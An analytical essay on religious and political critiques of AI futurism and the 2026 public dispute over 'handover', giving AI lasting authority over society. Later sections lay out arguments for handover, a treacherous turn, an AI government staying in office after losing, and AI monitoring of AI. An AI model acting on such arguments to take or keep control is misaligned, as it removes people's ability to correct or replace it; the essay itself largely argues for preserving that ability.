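David Noble, a historian at York University in Toronto, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology has religious roots. The book begins in the ninth century, when Christian thinkers connected the practical arts with redemption. They believed that Adam had lost his knowledge and his likeness to God, and that useful work might help people recover both. One of Noble's examples, according to Kirkus Reviews, is Columbus, who thought the Orinoco flowed from Eden. The book ends with atomic weapons,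 space travel, AI and genetic engineering.

A reviewer for Metanexus suspected that Noble had confused cause and effect. In the reviewer's view, people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian culture they justified them in Christian terms. China's history supports this view, since Chinese inventors produced paper, printing, gunpowder and the compass without the Christian hope of returning to Eden.

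In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, compared Moravec's and Kurzweil's books with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil rules, and good people suffer | Brains are slow and forgetful, and they die |
| What will end it | God's plan, soon | The evolution of technology, soon |
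| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and a universe turned into thinking machinery |
| New bodies | Glorified and angelic | Software that can be copied |
| The dead | Resurrected | Simulated |

Kurzweil is open about the movement's resemblance to religion. Geraci notes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written that we need a new religion.

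But the two kinds of apocalypse offer people different things. Jewish writers composed 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in AD 70, and they promised justice to people who had lost everything. Moravec and Kurzweil make no such promise, and in Kurzweil's version the people who can afford the early equipment benefit first.

### Geraci among the roboticists

Geraci also visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, to see whether roboticists believed any of this. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. In a survey he promoted on robotics websites, 30% of hobbyists had read at least one book of this kind.

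This is fairly weak evidence for a faith Geraci describes as "permeating many robotics communities". The hobbyists chose to answer the survey, and people can read a book without believing it. Geraci himself says Western robotics research mostly doesn't depend on these promises.

He found clearer signs of influence outside the laboratory. In 2007 a report from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. Kurzweil's Singularity University, which opened on a NASA site with money from Google, received more than 1,200 applications for its first 40 graduate places. In 2008 the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted a special report to the singularity. Most of its contributors, however, thought a computer equal to the brain was centuries away at best, a forecast that in 2026 looks much worse than Kurzweil's.

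Geraci's best evidence that religion shapes these hopes comes from Japan. In Shinto, objects as well as people have sacred power, and Shinto priests sometimes held ceremonies when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". In this tradition a robot can be sacred without replacing anyone or offering eternal life. But Japan built many robots without apocalyptic beliefs, which suggests that religion has more effect on what people expect from machines than on whether they build them. Geraci admits that the comparison needs far more data.

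### Does a religious shape make a forecast false?

Geraci writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that no apocalyptic vision has come true yet, which is a reason for doubt, but that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike ancient prophets, can point to actual machines.

Some religious-sounding promises have come true. Isaiah foretold that the ears of the deaf would be opened, and cochlear implants now let many deaf people hear. The failure of past apocalyptic predictions is also weaker evidence against extinction than against paradise, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

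A religious origin does weaken one kind of evidence, which is the forecaster's own confidence. Suppose you give a forecast a 10% chance before you hear anyone make it. Suppose also that experts would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. When you hear them make it, your estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 33%.

If a tradition of hoping for heaven would lead forecasters to make a prediction 80% of the time even when it is false, an initial estimate of 10% should rise only to 11%. Their confidence is then almost no evidence for the prediction, but it doesn't lower the estimate, and the performance of actual machines counts as much as before.

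The more serious charge, that believers ignore evidence, fits some people better than others. Kurzweil grades his own predictions and gives himself about twice the score that independent judges do, but Yudkowsky gave up the central belief of his youth when he found a flaw in it.

### Lanier's half a manifesto

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the movement from inside computing. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six beliefs that he found among his friends and colleagues:

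1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter.
4. Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
5. Faster hardware will make software better as well as quicker.
6. Computers will soon take command of life and matter, perhaps in about 2020.

Moravec held the second belief, but the list doesn't fit everyone. Kurzweil rejected the label and said he agreed with Lanier about the importance of experience.

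Lanier's main technical argument was against the fifth belief. His old laptop had indexed all its files in an hour. Ten years later, his far faster laptop needed the whole night, because he had more files and many computing tasks take more than twice as long when they double in size. He also argued that software was brittle because a single mistake could stop a program, and joked that a Windows crash would save humanity if robots ever set out to consume it.

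George Dyson, a historian of technology, replied on the website Edge that bad code was a blessing. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes Dyson's argument that messy code pushes computing towards methods that tolerate faults, as living cells do. Dyson was closer to what happened, since engineers can often delete many of the connections in a neural network and it still works nearly as well.

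Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, gave a longer reply. On Edge he accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a technology by this year's difficulties. In 1985 biochemists needed a year to read one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so finishing it in 15 years seemed absurd to them. If the amount they read doubled every year, however, the time needed, *n*, would be given by

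(2ⁿ − 1) ÷ 10,000 = 1,

which makes *n* a little over 13 years. The example is a good one for genomes, where everybody agrees on what counts as progress. It didn't show that software would improve in the same way, though in the end software improved enormously.

Lanier's other argument has held up better. He pointed out that a computer can pass for intelligent if people lower their standards. Americans were already borrowing money they didn't need because credit-rating programs rewarded it, which he described as making ourselves stupid so that the software seems smart. Lowered standards can't explain a machine that proves new theorems. But if a pharmacy's AI could handle only ten kinds of question, and the manager told Doreen to discourage customers from asking any others, the AI would appear to have replaced her even though customers were getting less help.

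The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw in Lanier's argument the same tension he had found in Weizenbaum's, between calling the dream impossible and calling it possible but dreadful. He thought Lanier's best position combined the two, with people who chased an impossible dream building something else that was harmful. The credit ratings are a small example of this.

Lanier's greatest fear was that the rich would become almost a separate species. He expected bad software to keep life-extending treatments expensive, so only a few people could live for centuries. He thought better software would make the treatments cheaper, but would also make biological weapons cheaper.

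He also blamed the forecasters for treating technology as though nobody was responsible for it, and called this "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

### Winner asks who gave permission

In his essay "Are Humans Obsolete?" (2002), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked who had authorised scientists and inventors to plan a future in which something else replaces human beings.

Buying a product can count as approving it when the product mainly affects the buyer. An inventor could fairly say of such products that nobody authorised the telephone either, and that customers approved it by buying it. But if Doreen's neighbour pays for an upgrade that makes ordinary people unemployable, the purchase shows only that the neighbour agreed.

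In April 2003, Winner and Kurzweil both testified about nanotechnology to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Winner proposed that panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, examine the social questions. The law that Congress passed that year mentioned citizens' panels as a way to gather public views, but the panels could only advise and had no power to stop research.

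### Seven movements under one name

The most ambitious of these histories is "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in April 2024 by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. The acronym covers seven movements, which Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines roughly as follows.

| Movement | Main idea | Associated with |
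|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to overcome human biological limits | Max More, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Settle space and create many kinds of posthuman mind | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (modern) | Nearly the same as extropianism | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason and decide better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
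| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important | Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's case, which draws on the movements' own writings, investigative reporting on their funding, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres make several claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that eugenicists developed transhumanism, that the other movements are closely tied to it, that the movements together drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that this race harms people now while talk of safety excuses the harm.

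Some critics trace transhumanism to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. There is a real link, as the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But Huxley's involvement does not by itself make a movement eugenic, since he also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund.

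Eugenics was so terrible because governments forced it on people. American states sterilised more than 60,000. Transhumanism differs greatly from eugenics because most transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements.

Gebru and Torres reply that the old prejudices survived along with the old interest in IQ, and they have some evidence. In 1996 Bostrom wrote on a transhumanist mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and called the email disgusting. Examples like this show that the prejudice existed among prominent members, but showing that it is unusually common in these movements would require comparing them with other groups.

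*Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their work and argues that the "humanity" in these utopias leaves out Black and marginalised people. That claim can be tested, regardless of what Huxley believed, by looking at who benefits and who is made worse off.

Brennan's main objection to treating the seven schools of thought as one bundle is that their members disagree about almost everything that matters. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for preventable deaths. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to be enhanced or to settle the galaxy.

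Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that enthusiasts and doomers have common origins. Brennan partly agrees and compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will be enormously important.

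The TESCREAL label helps explain where the arguments come from, but it doesn't show what a particular person wants. In October 2026 Torres defined it even more loosely, as a name for "the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". Under that definition, the claim that TESCREAL ideas shape Silicon Valley is nearly circular.

The Singularity Institute's ties to DeepMind's founders, and Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky, suggest these ideas helped start the AI race. But they explain much less about why it continues. Companies now expect to make a lot of money from AI, and governments want its military uses. If every transhumanist resigned tomorrow, most of the work would probably go on. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

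### The harms that safety is said to excuse

Gebru and Torres's strongest argument about present harm is that an engineer can test a system properly only if somebody has specified what it is for. A program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations can be tested against a list of known ones. Nobody can write such a list for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems with defined tasks. This argument doesn't depend on their claims about the movement's ancestry.

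Doreen is a general intelligence too, and nobody tested her on every possible question before she qualified. She passed exams, worked under supervision and can lose her licence. Regulators could treat a general AI similarly and approve it one use at a time. Gebru and Torres would still be right that a company shouldn't sell it for uses that nobody has checked. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* also argues that the field needs better-defined goals because vague ones make it hard to say what counts as good science.

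These critics also say that companies use fear of a future catastrophe to escape blame for what they do today. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a suspicion among AI ethics researchers that rich people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. Some companies may well use safety as an excuse. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down those companies' research, so they are probably not trying to protect the companies.

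In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about extinction from AI crowds out other worries. Reading about existential dangers made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't rule out that lawmakers with limited time might neglect one problem for the other.

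Longtermism raises a harder problem, because very large numbers can seem to justify almost anything. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10 million lives on average,

which would apparently justify killing a million people today. Torres fears that somebody will act on such sums. Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements treat them as paradoxes to solve, and that large effective altruist funders also pay to help people alive now. That is mostly reassuring, although a movement that relies on its members to ignore some of its arithmetic needs a clear rule about when.

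The sum also isn't needed to justify concern about AI. If there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone within 30 years, Doreen has enough reason to care without counting people who haven't been born yet.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) blames longtermism for Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is "a form of murder". But Andreessen was talking about car crashes and pandemics, which kill people now. The young Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI for the same reason, until he concluded that it might kill everyone.

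### Would posthumans keep us?

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that attention to Page and Sutton distracts from a larger group, the many people who would hate to see independent AIs replace humanity but still hope for posthumans. Posthumans are beings with far greater abilities than ours who began as people or descended from them. Torres distinguishes a "replacement view", in which posthumans take our place, from a "coexistence view", in which ordinary people live on beside them. Torres considers coexistence totally implausible because people would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

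In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres points out that many longtermists count posthumans as part of humanity. They could therefore keep a promise to prevent human extinction even if no *Homo sapiens* were left. Ord, for example, writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Torres is right that politicians and journalists should ask what such a promise covers.

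But the argument treats two different outcomes as one. In the first, everyone freely accepts treatments that change them a little at a time, until no unaltered humans remain. Nobody has died, and Doreen may be one of the posthumans. In the second, she refuses the treatments and the posthumans let her starve. The philosopher Derek Shiller has defended something closer to replacement, arguing that humanity should bring about its own extinction to free resources for artificial creatures with better lives. Most people who hope for enhancement don't want anything nearly that extreme.

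Some of Torres's examples are weak. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and that they carry risks. Torres treats transcendence as Amodei's ultimate goal, but Amodei doesn't say that in the passage. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky asking whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways", but the suggestion that people might therefore not be worth keeping is in Torres's words.

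The prediction that posthumans would discard us is more persuasive, though uncertain. Families look after relatives who will never be useful to them, and the first posthumans would have unaltered parents and friends, but it is unclear whether their affection would last for centuries. People who want coexistence should explain what would protect Doreen if it faded. A legal right to land and income would be a better start than an assurance that posthumans will be kind.

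### Superhuman at what?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes challenging Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. She asked him how a machine without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster.

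OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that standard, a machine could surpass a person without being able to do what matters most to that person's family. Years spent looking after a sick mother would not count, because nobody paid for the work. Weizenbaum made a similar complaint when he refused to measure people against computers.

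Vallor argues well for human worth but doesn't answer Bengio's warning about losing control, because a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything. She was also too confident in describing AI as "dark inside", since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Her point about worth would hold even if AI were conscious, because a machine that did everything better than Doreen still wouldn't make Doreen's life less valuable.

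### The politics of inevitability

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan of University College Cork says he thinks talk of superintelligence is mainly about power. He observes that its loudest prophets are the people building the machines. If people believe a godlike AI is inevitable, Altman and Musk can present themselves as the reluctant guardians we need, and ask for money and light regulation. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect warehouse workers whose movements are controlled by an algorithm.

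O'Sullivan's evidence on regulation is mixed. He is right that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That left American companies with fewer duties concerning future dangers and no new duties to warehouse workers.

O'Sullivan's suspicion also fits company bosses much better than it fits other people who fear superintelligence. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and the people who want a ban deny that the technology is inevitable. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) identifies O'Sullivan's real target, the belief that technology drives history by itself and is always better than other solutions.

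Lanier's remark about self-fulfilling prophecies helps to show when that belief does harm. Suppose two companies would both prefer a world in which neither builds a superintelligence. Each values that outcome at 3, racing at 2 whatever the other does, and stopping while its rival carries on at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops, a company should stop when

3*p* > 2, or *p* > 2/3.

If both believe that the race is inevitable, *p* is zero and they race, although both would rather not. Inspections could raise *p* by letting each company see what the other is doing. But if a company values winning alone at 4, racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is always more than 3*p*, so it will race even if it is certain its rival will stop. Persuading it that the future is open wouldn't be enough, and somebody would have to make racing worth less to it than stopping.

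## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

Altman and Amodei, whose companies are racing to build superintelligence, have published essays promising that it will bring longer lives and much greater wealth. In the autumn of 2026, a public argument broke out over whether people would still run their own affairs once they had these benefits.

### What Altman and Amodei promised

Amodei's predictions were more specific. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thought it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He suggested that by then doctors might be able to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about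 150.

His argument for 150 is weak. He called it "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. If half of a population dies in infancy and the other half at 80, life expectancy is 40. Saving every infant raises it to 80 without anyone living past 80. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself, which nobody has yet managed in people.

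On income, Amodei's "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current income per head within five to ten years. The sum roughly works. China's income per head is about five times as high after adjusting for prices, and ten years of 20% growth multiplies an economy by

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2,

which leaves a factor of about five once population growth is taken off. The growth rate is the doubtful part, since no large country has kept up 20% for a decade, and Amodei said he was hopeful rather than confident.

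He was vaguer about workers in rich countries. He expected people to find useful things to do alongside AI for a while, after which the present economic system would stop making sense. He thought a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer. He also suggested that AI systems might run the economy and hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment that would ultimately derive from human values.

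Amodei argued that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. This is true, but Doreen's job depends on customers needing a pharmacist, whether or not she is the best one. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) gives an example of a different loss. A friend of his used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run, and had a world record after a couple of days of typing prompts. Amodei is right that people can enjoy a game they will never win, but that doesn't address this case, because the friend got the record without playing the game.

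Altman promised less in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s and faster science to improve the quality of life enormously, but he didn't list diseases it would cure. He admitted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought the world would get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it had never been able to before, though he didn't recommend any. He also wrote that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and he hoped that the jobs of the distant future would look just as fake to us while feeling important to the people doing them. But modern office jobs exist because employers needed people to do them, and an employer with a cheaper machine has no reason to invent new jobs for the workers it replaces.

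Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) was much gloomier. He repeated a warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and called for progressive taxes and large donations from the newly rich. He wrote that people would have to stop tying their self-worth to the economic value they produce, a view close to Weizenbaum's. He also named AI companies, including his own, among the groups that might misuse the technology to seize power. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, was glad that Amodei had alerted people to the risks but complained that his calls to action were too weak.

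The essays also leave open who would be in charge. Altman wanted society to agree on broad limits for AI and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he didn't explain how billions of people would reach that agreement. In the economy Amodei described, AI systems rather than people would decide who gets what, one of the most important decisions in politics.

### Five versions of handover

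Handover means giving AI lasting authority over society's direction while humans go on living. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Against Against Handover*. In *AI*, the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) summarises Alexander's distinction between successionists, who want AI to rule the Earth even at humanity's expense, and handoverists, who put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander found the handoverist view plausible.

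He described five versions, and Parekh arranged them on a scale that starts with human rule. Most of the names come from politics. The right-hand column below describes what an AI built on each model would do, and the descriptions may differ in detail from Alexander's own terms.

| Version | The model behind the name | An AI on this model would |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic and several times removed elected governments | Leave daily politics to people but step in to protect basic principles |
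| President Claude | A head of government | Run the executive, perhaps under a constitution |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature | Share power with other benevolent AIs |
| Night Watchman | The minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud | Keep the peace and leave everything else alone |
| God | An all-powerful, benevolent ruler | Arrange the world as it sees fit |

Parekh puts the Night Watchman next to God, though it sounds like the most modest of the five. The placement makes sense because an AI that can stop anybody from starting a war or building a dangerous rival must be stronger than every army on Earth. People would have to trust it to use very little of its power.

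The fullest proposal for reaching any of these futures safely comes from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world deliberately adopts "mutually assured compute destruction". As with nuclear weapons, a country that cheated would risk losing what it valued most, in this case its computing hardware.

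The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, considers Plan A the most concrete account of handover available. Its great advantage over switching on a godlike AI right away is the extra ten years, which researchers could use to find out whether an AI deserves any authority. But people would still need to work out how much authority to give it and how to get it back.

### The argument for handing over

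The case for handover runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would make better decisions than people.
2. Refusing its decisions would therefore cost lives.
3. People can't keep control for long, or only a few of them will.
4. So people should hand control to an aligned superintelligence.

Supporters often begin with self-driving cars. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) describes their argument that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control starts to look irrational, or even unethical.

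This is a serious argument, because a human check can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI in Doreen's pharmacy handles 100,000 prescriptions and gets ten wrong. Doreen can overrule it, and she catches eight of the ten mistakes. But she also wrongly overrules one in every thousand correct decisions, which adds about 100 mistakes. The pharmacy now makes about 102 errors instead of ten, and some of them could kill people, so her patients would be better off if she gave up her veto.

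But she can give up her veto without the public giving up its power to replace the AI. If deaths at the pharmacy rose, a regulator could withdraw the system and install another without overruling any individual prescription. The car argument supports letting machines make particular decisions, but not giving up the power to replace them.

Altman made a similar point in November 2026, saying that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" is "a terrible sales pitch". Nobody has shown that a cure requires this. An AI can design the drug, and people can still decide whether to approve it. Approval might take a year, during which many people would die. That is a good reason to speed up approvals, which voters could do without giving up control of government.

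### Better at deciding what?

The claim that a superintelligence would decide better is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose Leeds can afford either a dementia unit or a larger maternity ward, but not both. An AI may predict far more accurately than any council how many people each would help and by how much. It would still have to weigh a few babies' lives against easier final years for hundreds of old people, and the residents of Leeds disagree about how to do that.

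A supporter could answer that a fully aligned AI would weigh these things as people do, but people weigh them differently, so the AI would have to choose whose weights to use. Elections make that choice crudely, but the losing side can try again at the next one. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition was meant to avoid having to choose, but it didn't give the losing side another chance.

### Checking a god

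As Teslo reads him, Alexander would prefer to hand control to a godlike AI. If people had built one and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that it was benevolent.

The comparison with cars shows how hard this would be. American drivers kill roughly 1.26 people per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a self-driving fleet is at least as safe, you would need about 240 million miles without a death, which a large fleet can cover fairly quickly. Now suppose you want the same confidence that an AI government has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The number of years, *n*, that it would have to govern without one is given by

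(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05,

which makes *n* about 3,000. There is also only one world to test it on.

Besides waiting, researchers could test the AI on millions of smaller decisions, run simulations and look inside it for bad intentions. These tests are worth having, but passing them wouldn't rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a smaller decision doesn't give the AI the chance to take over. Alexander's condition that people should be satisfied first is sensible, but people in a hurry are easily satisfied, and there may be nobody who can honestly meet it.

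### Consent and a way back

Teslo's other main objections are about democracy. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under a handover, or when most of humanity would agree to one.

Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, and concludes that they don't regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. The results of polls about unfamiliar futures depend a lot on how the pollster describes those futures, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Still, the survey is some evidence that the public, who would have to agree to a handover, would not welcome one.

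Even a large majority in favour might not be enough to justify permanently handing control to AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom doesn't let a person sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justified it. A permanent handover has the same problem and also binds people who never voted. Constitutions bind people who didn't choose them too, but later generations can amend a constitution, whereas they couldn't reverse a permanent handover.

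It makes a great difference, then, whether people can take the power back. Imagine an AI that really does have only a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of going badly wrong, whether from a hidden flaw or from changes it makes to itself. If people can replace it, they suffer for a time and recover. If they can't, the chance that it is still governing well after 1,000 years is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

An AI president that must face an election passes this test if it would leave office after losing. But an AI strong enough to protect everyone from rivals might also be able to remain in office after losing.

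### Can people keep control?

The hardest argument for handover to answer is that human control won't last. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handover, but he finds every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. He writes that "The Plan is No Plan," and thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer.

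Mowshowitz discusses one attempt at a plan, from the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. Well-behaved systems would have to stay far enough ahead of badly behaved ones to stop them from endangering the world. Mowshowitz likes Barak's post but notes that the approach needs a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

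An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that control tends to slip because the organisations that did best in recent decades were those that gave more of themselves to machines, whatever their original goals. Kulveit and colleagues described much the same pressure in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also threatens the moderate kinds of handover. If competition makes people give up power they meant to keep, President Claude could become God without anybody voting for the change.

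Supporters also fear that control will fall to a few people. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because their own governments could stop them. Nonplus admits that the numbers come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but a risk anywhere near 23% would be alarming.

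Handing control to a benevolent AI is an odd remedy for human tyranny, because it removes the danger only after the most dangerous moment has passed. Before anyone can tell an AI to arrange the world, somebody has to control an AI capable of doing so, and that person could give it a different instruction. A tyrant wouldn't choose to hand over power, and a decent ruler could share it with other people instead.

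Human control is probably fragile, but that is at least as good a reason to slow down as to hand control to AI. Plan A's ten-year delay and the proposed bans on superintelligence both respond to this danger, and they leave people able to change their minds.

### The argument becomes public

Teslo's *Handing over humanity* appeared on 11 November 2026, three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. It opens with an employee of a large AI company telling her that humanity will end up under a benevolent AI. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he preferred it to everybody dying. She came to believe that many people in the industry thought this way.

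According to Parekh, Teslo informally estimated from conversations that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the large companies held some version of this view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside those companies. The people she met in her first weeks in a city were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 30 people, ten of whom favoured handover, would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The estimate also covers very different attitudes. Parekh describes people who hold "some version" of the view, from enthusiasts to the resigned, while Connor Williams restates the estimate as the share who support handover. The man in Teslo's opening scene expects a handover, but counting him as a supporter would be misleading.

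On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley told his followers on X that everyone thinking about AI should learn the word "handoverism". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier in the month, Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at The New York Times's DealBook Summit and said people needed to stay in control as systems improved, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

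Mills's report was published on the morning of 25 November. Unnamed sources told her that people at Anthropic commonly thought humans should let a superintelligence make some of their decisions for them. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills also described an old product vision slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

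Amodei replied on X the same day, denying that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI and calling the suggestion absurd. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from beginning to end. He accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adapt.

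He also accused some AI chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

Ten days later, on 5 December, Williams published a reply, stating in its title that he didn't believe Amodei. He argued that one could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

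### What people said, and what others said about them

Much of the dispute concerns people's private views, so it helps to separate their public statements from other people's accounts of them.

| Person | What they said | What others attribute to them |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | He would let a fully aligned godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's | Teslo thinks God is his favourite of the five versions |
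| Sam Altman | A gradual handover is a "terrible idea" | The commentator Andrew Curran hears veiled jabs at Amodei |
| Alexandr Wang | People shouldn't accept a handover of society | Mills presents his post as part of the pushback against Anthropic's view, though he didn't name the company |
| Dario Amodei | Handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea", but people will want to turn over "life-critical" decisions | Mills's critics see handover as his worldview, and Williams agrees |
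| Tom Brown, co-founder of Anthropic | A 2025 interview, which Teslo and Gurley quote | Parekh says he expects a "handoff" |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | The view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and some people there think it is good | |

Rivalry may have influenced the reporting. Ball and Altman work for Anthropic's main competitor, and Mowshowitz thinks the phrase "top AI executives" in the Axios report was largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. Amodei also had reason to reassure people, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public six days earlier. Ball called the belief in handover the "silent consensus", but Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly disowned it.

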